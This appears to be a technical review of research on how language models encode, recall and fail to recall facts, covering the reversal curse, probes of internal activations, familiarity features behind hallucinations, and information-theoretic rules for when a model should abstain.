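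GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about 25% to 33%. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20% of those that weren't encoded. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, date from late 2025, so the percentages may differ for current models.

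Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger mainly improves encoding. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were encoded but not recalled rose from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest, but the larger models had also encoded many more facts. The smallest model directly recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded and the largest recalled 47%, so size seems to help with recall too.

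Gemini 3 Pro had more trouble recalling rare facts, even when it had encoded them. It encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages. This is a problem for the theory that a model stores facts above a certain frequency and nothing about the rest. Under that theory, the rare facts the model encoded should all be above the cutoff, yet it failed to directly recall more than a third of them.

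### Facts stored under the wrong key

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li produced this kind of failure in a controlled experiment. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models memorized the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences.

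Lack of storage capacity can't explain the failure. The biographies contain about 47 bits per person, or less than 5 million bits in total. Even the smallest of these models has 124 million parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter it could hold about 250 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the models' activations at different points in the biography. In models trained on single biographies, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In models trained on varied biographies, it was nearly always right as soon as the person's name had appeared.

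The first kind of model had therefore linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birthday, home town and university. A question with only the name doesn't supply enough of that text for the model to produce the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li found a smaller version of this problem in dates. Some models could give a person's full birth date but not the year alone, because they had always produced the month and day first.

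Famous subjects naturally appear in many wordings, which may be why rare facts are harder to recall. This variety may also explain why rewording made no significant difference in Calderon and colleagues' tests. Rewording did sharply raise the error rate when Wang and colleagues taught a model invented facts in only two sentence templates.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Varied wording doesn't help with every kind of question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Their training sentences described invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" (quoted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). A model that has learned this sentence may name the film when asked about Barrington but fail to name Barrington when asked who directed the film.

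The reversed question has to follow from the original fact, and swapping the words doesn't always ensure that it does. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by the inverse relation, such as "was directed by" for "directed".

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, accuracy was close to zero on reversed questions, which give facts about a person and ask for the name, even with five varied biographies per person. It improved only when the training text put some of the facts before the name. When they gave GPT-4 a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. With the Bible, it could find the previous verse by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number.

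Training on more text doesn't remove the problem, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the reverse order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports some success with training on each text a second time in reverse order, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

The effect was milder in Calderon and colleagues' study. For the encoded facts, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions correctly and 74% of reversed ones. When the models chose from four options, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the connection in both directions and fail only at producing the answer.

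That inference is weaker than it looks, because choosing one of four options takes only 2 bits, while naming one band out of several thousand takes more than 10. A model could store enough to rule out three options and still be unable to name the band. People can also recognize a word without being close to recalling it. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) notes that only a minority of cases in which people recognize a word but can't recall it are tip-of-the-tongue states.

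Models may also need extra memory to answer in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) suggests that models that pass reversal tests store the two directions as separate entries, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' results for companies and their registration numbers. If each direction needs its own entry, a failed reversal can also be a storage failure, because the missing entry would have taken up memory.

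### Knowledge that shows inside a model but not in its answers

Some researchers look for unrecalled facts in a model's activations. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured how often different scoring methods ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The external methods used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. The internal method was a classifier trained on the model's activations for other questions.

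The internal method scored 40% higher on average than the best external one, and the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, but the classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all the wrong answers. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

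Ranking a list also takes fewer bits than producing an answer. If the samples contain the right answer and 15 different wrong ones, picking the right one takes 4 bits, while naming one author out of a million takes about 20. The results are good evidence that the models' weights hold more about these facts than can be seen in their answers, but not that the weights always hold enough to identify the answer without a list. When the researchers used the classifier to choose among the answers the models had produced, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

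### Why does thinking help with simple facts?

Thinking can help a model answer even questions that take no reasoning, such as naming a band's bassist. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons. The first is that thinking gives the model extra computation, which accounts for at least part of the benefit. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, which contains no information about the answer. On a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. The gain was largest at around 2,000 tokens of filler and then shrank.

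The second reason is that related facts help the model recall the answer. Without thinking, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it named him correctly after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the model's thoughts, removed statements that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the question with thinking switched off. The facts helped more than filler of similar length.

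False facts in the model's reasoning can lead it to a wrong answer. When all the facts in its reasoning were true, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think became more consistently right when they did so. More varied answers would raise the chance of getting one right by luck, but would not explain this consistency. The Gemma models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, became more likely to get at least one of eight attempts right but less consistent.

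If a model fails a question without thinking but answers it reliably with thinking, the data-processing inequality implies that its weights already held most of the necessary information. In Calderon and colleagues' study, this applies to about 15% of all the facts for Gemini 3 Pro and about 21% for GPT-5. These cases are the best evidence that a model can fail to recall a fact it has stored.

### Are the other unrecalled facts fully stored?

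The case is weaker for facts that a model completes in the article but can't recall even with thinking, because the article supplies clues. Suppose a bassist's name takes 10 bits to identify and the weights hold 6 of them. If the band's city, period and other members narrow the remaining possibilities 16-fold, the article supplies the other 4 bits. A model with this lossy memory would pass the encoding test and fail the recall test, although it has stored the name only partially.

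Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that nobody could guess from the text. The smallest models scored low, which suggests that clues in the text are seldom enough on their own, but larger models may be better at using them. Cooper and colleagues checked their extraction results on text from after the model's training, and the same check would show how much clues alone can raise the encoding score.

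Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models just the first token of the right answer. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. But they point out that anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without knowing the answer.

To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token with a wrong one that fitted the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. They used questions for which the correct token wasn't among the model's top candidates. The four models tested continued more confidently from the correct token than from the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. A model would score 65% if it recognized the correct token in 30% of cases and guessed in the rest. So the weights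 hold some information about these answers, but the clue may account for many of the corrections.

The scoring also widens the gap between encoding and recall, because a model has to pass only one of two encoding tasks but all four recall questions. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would count as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. Real results aren't independent, but the reversed questions clearly lower the score. When GPT-5 had to answer only the forward questions, which are closer to how the articles present the facts, it failed on 17% of the facts it had encoded.

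Wikipedia facts are also unusually common in training data. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could test small models too. Their finding that encoding is nearly complete therefore can't be extended to obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* still found large gains from model size on those.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports a similar effect of size on 1,094 questions about little-known subjects for which sources document more than one answer. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all the documented answers 5.48% of the time on average, while the best model with more than a trillion parameters did so 52.38% of the time. The three strongest models failed to give any documented answer on only 2% to 3% of the questions. More thinking helped some leading models give complete answers, but it could make smaller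 models leave out the less prominent answer.

The Gemma results suggest that larger models recall more of what they have stored, so their higher accuracy doesn't prove that smaller models lacked storage. In the leading models, failed recall seems to be a larger problem than limited storage for common facts. Both explanations remain plausible for obscure facts, and an accuracy test alone can't distinguish between them.

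### Counting only the information a decoder can use

Mutual information counts every bit that the weights hold about a fact, including bits that no practical question can reach. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the problem with encrypted messages. They have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code. The paper proposes a measure that depends on what the decoder is able to do:

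I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

V is the set of prediction methods available to the decoder. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprisal about Y that any of these methods can achieve without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest they can achieve when given X. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X). If V includes every possible method, usable information equals the mutual information between X and Y.

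To apply this measure to a fact asked forwards and backwards, let X be the model's weights and Y the answer, and allow the decoder to put one question to the model and read off its probabilities, with no reasoning before the answer. Suppose there are 1,024 directors who have each made one film, and the director's name always comes before the film's in the training text. Without the weights, identifying a film or a director takes 10 bits.

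When the model is asked which film Daphne Barrington directed, it gives the right title a probability of 0.9, so the surprisal is 0.15 bits. If it does equally well for the other directors, the weights provide 9.85 bits of usable information per film. When it is asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, it gives all 1,024 directors the same probability. The surprisal is still 10 bits, so the usable information is zero.

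The decoder can query the model about each director and choose the one for whom the model gives *A Journey Through Time* the highest probability. This nearly always identifies Barrington. The weights therefore held almost all of the 10 bits needed to answer the reversed question, but retrieving them took 1,024 queries and a list of directors. Without the list, searching through everyone alive would take about 8 billion queries.

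*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can also be negative for a single question. If the model confidently names the wrong director and gives Barrington a probability of 1 in 4,096, the surprisal is 12 bits and the usable information is −2 bits. The decoder would have done better ignoring the model and giving every director an equal chance.

Thinking gives the decoder more methods, so it can raise the usable information without adding any bits to the weights. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes more generally that processing can make existing information easier to use without violating the data-processing inequality. The opening of a Wikipedia article also helps the decoder, but it may contain information about the answer. A fair measure of what the weights contribute has to subtract the information that opening provides.

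The theorems on lossy storage hold for every decoder, so limits on recall can only add to the predicted errors. The theorems don't determine how many errors to add, because that depends on how each fact is worded and ordered in the training text as well as on how many bits it contains. A developer can change the wording without collecting new facts. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small model to rewrite rare but important documents in several ways before training begins, because teaching the finished model to answer questions is often too late.

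## Can a model tell its memories from its guesses?

When a model guesses the birthdays of people it has no record of, no inspection of the model could pick out the lucky hits, because the weights hold no information about the dates. A similar limit applies to any signal that marks a fact as stored. Such a signal is itself information about the training data, so it takes up memory too. Let T record whether a fact was in the training data, Q be the question, W the weights, and S any signal computed from the weights and the question. By the data-processing inequality,

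I(S; T | Q) ≤ I(W; T | Q).

The "| Q" means that both sides leave out whatever the question already reveals.

Still, a useful signal can take up little of a model's capacity. Guo and Li's formula for thresholds also gives the minimum number of bits needed to recognize known names, if these are a tiny share of all possible names and their spelling gives no clue that they are known. A yes-or-no signal that accepts 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones takes at least 2.5 bits per known name. One that accepts 99% of known names and 1% of unknown ones takes at least 6.5 bits. For 10 million known names, the stricter signal needs at least 65 million bits, or about 33 million parameters at 2 bits each, which is about 2% of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

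A model can recognize a name without having stored a particular fact about the person. Suppose it has stored each of six facts for half the people it recognizes, with no pattern to the gaps. A complete record of the gaps takes one more bit per fact, or six per person. A large model could store that too, so only experiments can show how good these signals are in practice.

### Do models recognize familiar names?

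*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, was an early test of self-knowledge. Models proposed answers and then estimated the probability that each was true. The accuracy and calibration of these estimates were encouraging on a range of tasks. The researchers also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would know the answer. These predictions generalized only partly to new kinds of task, where they were less well calibrated.

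Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) later looked for the source of such estimates inside the model in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

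These features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Both effects were weaker in two larger models. The researchers had found the features in the base model, before chat training, so chat training seems to have connected refusals to a recognition signal that pretraining had already produced.

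Researchers often rate such signals by their AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUROC is the probability that the signal ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The two yes-or-no name signals that take 2.5 and 6.5 bits would score 0.9 and 0.99.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. A simple classifier on the activations separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. A measure of how concentrated the activations were also separated famous names from obscure real ones, at 0.96 or higher, so the signal isn't only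 a reaction to odd-looking invented names. Even the smallest model recognized the famous names, as one would expect if recognition takes so little memory.

### How a familiar name can lead to a false answer

The models could recognize an athlete and still get facts about them wrong. The smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes fully correctly, and the largest described 19 that way. When Brzezinka required only the key facts to be correct, the counts rose to 6 and 33. Small models usually identified the person but added invented achievements.

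Signals that separated right answers from wrong ones were much less dependable. The classifier reached 0.93 for the largest model, but results varied between models and marking schemes, and all of them are based on the same 42 athletes. The models' 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes included only two refusals and one hedged reply.

A model probably learns to recognize a person's name before it learns their birthday because the name appears far more often in training text and so passes the frequency cutoff for storage sooner.

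Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how features for familiar names can produce a false answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer because one group of features promotes the reply that it lacks the information. Features for familiar names suppress that group, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan's sport but declines the same question about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the familiarity features, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

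The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he had not written. Several familiarity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model decline. Without any suppression, it also declined to name a paper by a less well-known researcher. Once a familiar name has switched off the refusal, the model gives the most plausible answer it can, such as a famous paper from the right field.

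This account is based on a few prompts. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the features probably explain only part of the behaviour.

Whether a model invents an answer depends on the kind of fact as well as the name. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about made-up subjects, using 15 relations such as a landmark's country or a company's chief executive. A relation is nearly linear if one fixed formula turns the model's representation of any subject into roughly that of its answer. The more linear the relation, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. One invented answer placed the fictional Tedoso Hall in the United States.

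Such a formula produces an answer whether or not the model learned one in training, just as the retrieval structure returned "girl" or "boy" for any string. But the correlation covers only 15 relations, which also differ in how easy it is to guess a plausible answer.

### Some errors look like recall from the inside

A false answer can also come from something the model did learn. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but training text often mentions him and Chicago together. A model has no such link when it says that an unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

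To tell the two kinds of error apart, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as *associated* if the predictions changed more than they did for the average correct answer, and as *unassociated* otherwise. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 prompts correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

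Existing detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, they scored between 0.48 and 0.69, and the low end of that range is close to chance. After being trained to decline, the model refused 82% of the prompts that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

This resemblance comes partly from how the errors were sorted, because an error counted as associated only if it relied on the name as heavily as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues therefore also disturbed other parts of the computation, and the associated errors again behaved like correct answers.

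Of these findings, this one comes closest to Guo and Li's theorem, in which some false claims get the same score as facts. The cause looks different, though, because the theorem's false claims are arbitrary, like non-members that happen to pass a Bloom filter, whereas "Chicago" comes from a true connection. The model may have kept that connection but lost what kind it was, which would be a compression error, or it may have failed to retrieve "Honolulu". The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

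### How does a model decide whether to answer?

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how models choose between answering and abstaining just before the first word of a reply. At that point, the model has a score for every possible first token. They took the highest score of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive difference favours answering, and the sign of the difference matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

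Across ten models from five families and three sets of questions, this difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81. This means that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. But the score was in favour of answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

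The score is a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers, so Nguyen and colleagues could trace where it came from. A small group of components, typically about 5%, had most of the influence. Components that favour answering tend to come in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. Even when the model abstained, the running total favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers and then fell sharply. When the model wrongly answered, this late drop was too small to make it abstain.

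Amplifying the late components up to threefold reduced false answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but it raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Even thousandfold amplification left many false answers. Strongly amplifying the answering components, by contrast, removed nearly all needless abstentions.

A small separate network did better by reading the individual contributions instead of their sum. It raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points, to 81.4%, cut needless abstentions to 12.7%, and raised the AUROC by 8.2 points. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a better threshold can't fully explain the improvement. The individual contributions held information about answerability that was lost when the model added them up.

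None of the three question sets tests for forgotten facts, however. One consists of questions that have no definitive answer, another pairs questions with a passage that lacks the answer, and the third leaves out a document needed to answer. In all three, the wording or the accompanying text can reveal the problem. A model can notice that a passage doesn't mention a date without any record of its training data. But a question about a forgotten birthday looks the same as one about a remembered birthday, so the model can only tell them apart using its weights. The results therefore show that models make poor use of a signal, but it is a different kind of signal from the one they need to honestly know an answer.

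### Confident errors about facts the model had stored

Memory limits also can't explain every confident error. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and put them in two new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students prepare for a test, and the text contains spelling mistakes and says that guessing is better than not answering. The model then got some of the questions wrong.

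For each model, the researchers chose the confidence threshold that best separated these errors from correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above that threshold. In the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model, about 20% of the errors in the child setting had a probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

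Any imperfect signal leaves some errors above the threshold, so the percentages alone could reflect chance. Simhi and colleagues therefore compared the confident errors in the two settings and found that they overlapped far more than random subsets of errors would, so certain facts seem prone to confident error. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for random subsets.

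The prompts were designed to cause mistakes, so the study doesn't estimate how common such errors are in ordinary use. It does show that a model can store a fact and retrieve it under one wording but fail at both retrieval and separation under another, so using more memory for the fact would not obviously help.

### Can training teach a model to notice missing evidence?

A model can also lose information from its working memory, the stored results of its computations on the text in front of it. To save space, engineers sometimes delete the entries that seem least important. In *Compression-Aware Abstention*, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer when the necessary evidence remained and to abstain when it didn't. They mostly simulated the deletions by cutting words from the prompt. On 366 test questions whose evidence had been removed, confident wrong answers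 fell from 232 to 7.

The model could have used the amount of deleted text to decide whether to answer, because the evidence is usually gone when little text remains and usually survives when most of it remains. A rule that used only the share of text left made the right choice 93% of the time, while the trained model gave the right response 86% of the time. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari therefore tested prompts of equal length and found that the model had learned something about the evidence itself. It tended to answer when given the most important half of the text, and one version abstained on all 22 questions when given the least important half.

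The model had also learned the shortcut. In seven test cases, 80% of the text remained but the crucial words were missing, and three separately trained copies of the model made up answers in the same four. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari think the model relies heavily on how much text survives and in what pattern, and hasn't fully learned to check for the specific evidence it needs. Seven cases are very few, but the mistake resembles the one about Karpathy: the model has plenty of related material and seems to use it in place of the missing fact.

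### Is the signal missing, or does the model fail to use it?

If a detector can separate true answers from false ones, the information was available, but a detector's failure is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a better detector might succeed. By this test, much of the evidence suggests that models have signals they don't use. The Polish models distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly but described both with the same assurance. In the earlier experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a classifier could sometimes pick out the right answer even though the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts.

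Cheang and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of how much a model could gain from better use of such a signal. Llama 3 8B got 29% of the prompts right. If it had withheld every unassociated error and nothing else, 71% of its remaining answers would have been right. Real detectors are imperfect, so 71% is the most the signal could achieve, whether the developer builds it into training or tells the model how confident it must be.

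The remaining 29% would be associated errors, which the detectors couldn't reliably flag. These errors are most common for famous subjects, where users might least expect them. They made up 14% of all answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, but only 1% for those with the fewest. A model that declines only when a name is unfamiliar would therefore miss many of its errors about famous people.

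Nobody has shown that these errors are inseparable in the theorem's sense, because none of these studies measured how much memory the models had for the facts in question. Guo and Li's models came close to the limit, but they were tiny. A language model is most likely to have stored facts about famous subjects, so a shortage of memory seems an unlikely cause of most associated errors about them. Failed retrieval and misleading associations seem more likely. The theorem's prediction is more plausible for obscure facts, since the model may hold only a few bits about each.

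Enlarging a model while keeping its training data the same can distinguish a lack of memory from a lack of data. This test could also help explain inseparable errors if researchers used the best available detector on each model. If those errors persist in a model with ample room for every fact, the cause lies in how the model retrieves facts or uses its signals. Most of the open models in these studies had fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the balance between limited memory and these other problems may differ in the largest current systems.

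## Can compression theory say when a model should decline to answer?

A model with an imperfect signal for what it knows still needs a rule for when to answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*)L on average. This beats the 0 for abstaining when

*p* > L/(1 + L).

If *t* stands for the right-hand side, the rule is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*, and the penalty L equals *t*/(1 − *t*). With no penalty, *t* is zero, so any chance of being right justifies a guess. A penalty of 1 point puts *t* at 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. C. K. Chow analysed this kind of rule in a 1970 paper on pattern-recognition machines that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

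The threshold is derived from how much harm an error would do, without using compression theory. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator. A model should therefore be more certain before it states the limit, even if its weights store the same number of bits about both.

Chow's rule also treats the model's use of its memory as fixed. In the 160-bit example, a penalty of 0.45 puts *t* at 31%. The lossy code was right 35% of the time, so under the rule it answers every question, but the exact code would score nearly twice as much.

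### Stating the threshold in the question

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. Of ten widely used evaluations that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.08 points.

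In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued for changing the scoring of existing benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests. They proposed stating the scoring rule in the question itself, either as a penalty for wrong answers or as partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer and a wrong answer earns nothing, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A penalty of 3 for wrong answers sets the same threshold.

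If the question includes the scoring rule, a model doesn't need one policy for every situation. When told that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini guessed too and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

Stating a penalty of 1 also raised the scores of four leading models that Kalai and colleagues queried in February 2026. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.07 to 0.14, and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.43 to 0.46. They then had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This safeguard raised every model's score when a penalty was stated. Without a stated rule, it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have reason to leave it out.

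Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely specify a threshold when they ask a question. Their scoring also does not account for hedged replies such as "I would guess", which may be the most useful response when the weights hold only part of a fact.

### The same memory can call for different decisions

To apply Chow's rule, a model needs the probability that its answer is right, which depends on both what the model has stored and what share of the claims people put to it are true. As an example constructed for this report, suppose a model accepts every stored fact and 5% of false claims, which requires at least 4.3 bits per fact if facts are rare among all possible claims. If people put 1,000 claims to the model and half are facts, it accepts 500 facts and 25 false claims, so 95% of the claims it accepts are true. If only 1% are facts, it accepts 10 facts and about 50 false claims,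 so 17% of the claims it accepts are true.

The weights are the same in both cases, but with *t* at 75%, the model should assert the claims it accepts in the first case and decline to assert them in the second. A model trained on equal numbers of facts and false claims would give every accepted claim a probability of 95%, even when the correct probability was 17%.

If *f* is the share of facts among the claims people ask about, a model that accepts every fact can meet the threshold only if its memory per fact, *b*, satisfies

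*b* ≥ log₂(*t*/(1 − *t*)) + log₂((1 − *f*)/*f*).

The first term is set by the cost of an error and the second by the mix of questions. Compression theory deals only with *b*. The table gives some values:

| Share of claims that are facts | Chance that an accepted claim is true, at 5% false positives | Bits per fact needed for *t* = 75% | Bits per fact needed for *t* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
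| 10% | 69% | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 17% | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 11.5 | 13.1 |

Making facts ten times rarer among the questions therefore raises the memory needed by about as much as making the penalty for errors ten times larger. A model that forgets some of its facts needs fewer bits.

If a model has too little memory, a stricter cutoff for accepting claims may not help, because an optimal model gives the same score to the facts and to the false claims it accepts. Under Chow's rule, the model then declines every claim it would otherwise accept, including the facts it has stored.

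The same arithmetic applies to open questions such as "When was she born?", where people the model has no record of take the place of the false claims. Most questions on a quiz app may be about people the model knows, while most on a genealogy site may be about people it doesn't. Capacity alone therefore cannot determine the threshold on a model's score, even after someone has decided how bad an error is.

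### A threshold measured in bits

In *Predictable Compression Failures: Why Language Models Actually Hallucinate*, Chlon, Karim and Chlon (2025) make the most direct attempt to derive an abstention rule from information theory. In their setting, a model reads several passages of evidence and gives a yes-or-no verdict. The order of the passages shouldn't matter, but it often changes the model's probabilities, so they shuffle the passages several times and average the results.

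Let *q* be the average probability that the model gives to a verdict, and let *p* be the probability that a reference distribution P gives to it. Write S for the model's prediction under one ordering. Chlon and colleagues prove that

average KL(P ‖ S) ≥ *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The left-hand side is the *information budget*, in nats. The right-hand side is the least information needed to raise the verdict's probability from *q* to *p*. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which implies that reducing a full prediction to a yes or no cannot increase the divergence.

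To turn this into a rule, a developer chooses a target reliability, such as 95%, and substitutes it for *p*. Reaching 95% takes at least 1.99 nats (2.9 bits) from 10%, 1.4 bits from 30%, and 5.1 bits from 2%. Chlon and colleagues call this requirement "Bits-to-Trust". To be cautious, they calculate it from the lowest probability that any ordering produces. The system answers if the budget is at least as large as the requirement, and otherwise abstains or looks for more evidence.

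The cutoff of 1 is fixed in advance, but the developer chooses the 95%, so the rule still depends on how serious an error would be. The inequality also gives only the minimum budget needed for the target reliability, so exceeding it doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right.

#### What the audit measured

Chlon and colleagues tested the rule on 528 held-out questions with one model, Gemma 2 9B, which they had fine-tuned on data from the same four collections. The 95% interval was 0.0% to 0.7% for the hallucination rate and 20.6% to 27.9% for the abstention rate.

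However, only 80.5% of the model's roughly 400 answers were correct, well short of the 95% reliability in the paper's worked examples. Since about 78 answers were wrong, "hallucination" in the audit must mean something narrower than a wrong answer. Chlon and colleagues didn't compare their rule with existing detectors, so the audit doesn't show whether a simple confidence threshold would have done as well.

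#### The rule needs to know the right answer

The information budget measures how far the model's prediction is from the reference P, which represents the correct verdict. In the audit, P came from the known correct labels. A deployed system has no such labels, so it would have to estimate P, and the inequality does not bound the error in that estimate.

The published budgets also don't seem to follow from the formula. If P gives the right verdict a probability of 1, the budget is the model's surprisal at that verdict, which is largest when the model is most wrong and zero when it is right and certain. But a table in the paper shows the budget rising from 0.83 nats where the average probability is 0 to 2.95 nats where it is 1. The paper's first version also reports a correlation of 0.80 between the budget and the number of supporting passages, while the appendix of the later version gives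 −0.80.

Any count of the bits a model holds about a single fact requires the true answer, because it measures the drop in surprisal at that answer. Researchers can use such counts to study models when they already know the answers. To decide whether to answer a new question, a system can use only the model's own confidence and similar signals.

#### From a general theory to yes-or-no verdicts

The first version of the paper made much broader claims. It described hallucinations as arising deterministically whenever the information budget is too small, and presented the theory as a way to predict and prevent them. Its best evidence is an experiment in which each question came with four passages, zero to three of which supported the answer. Increasing the number of supporting passages from zero to three raised accuracy by 45.6 percentage points and cut hallucinations by 17.6. This shows that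 relevant passages reduce errors, but the passages were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure what the weights contain.

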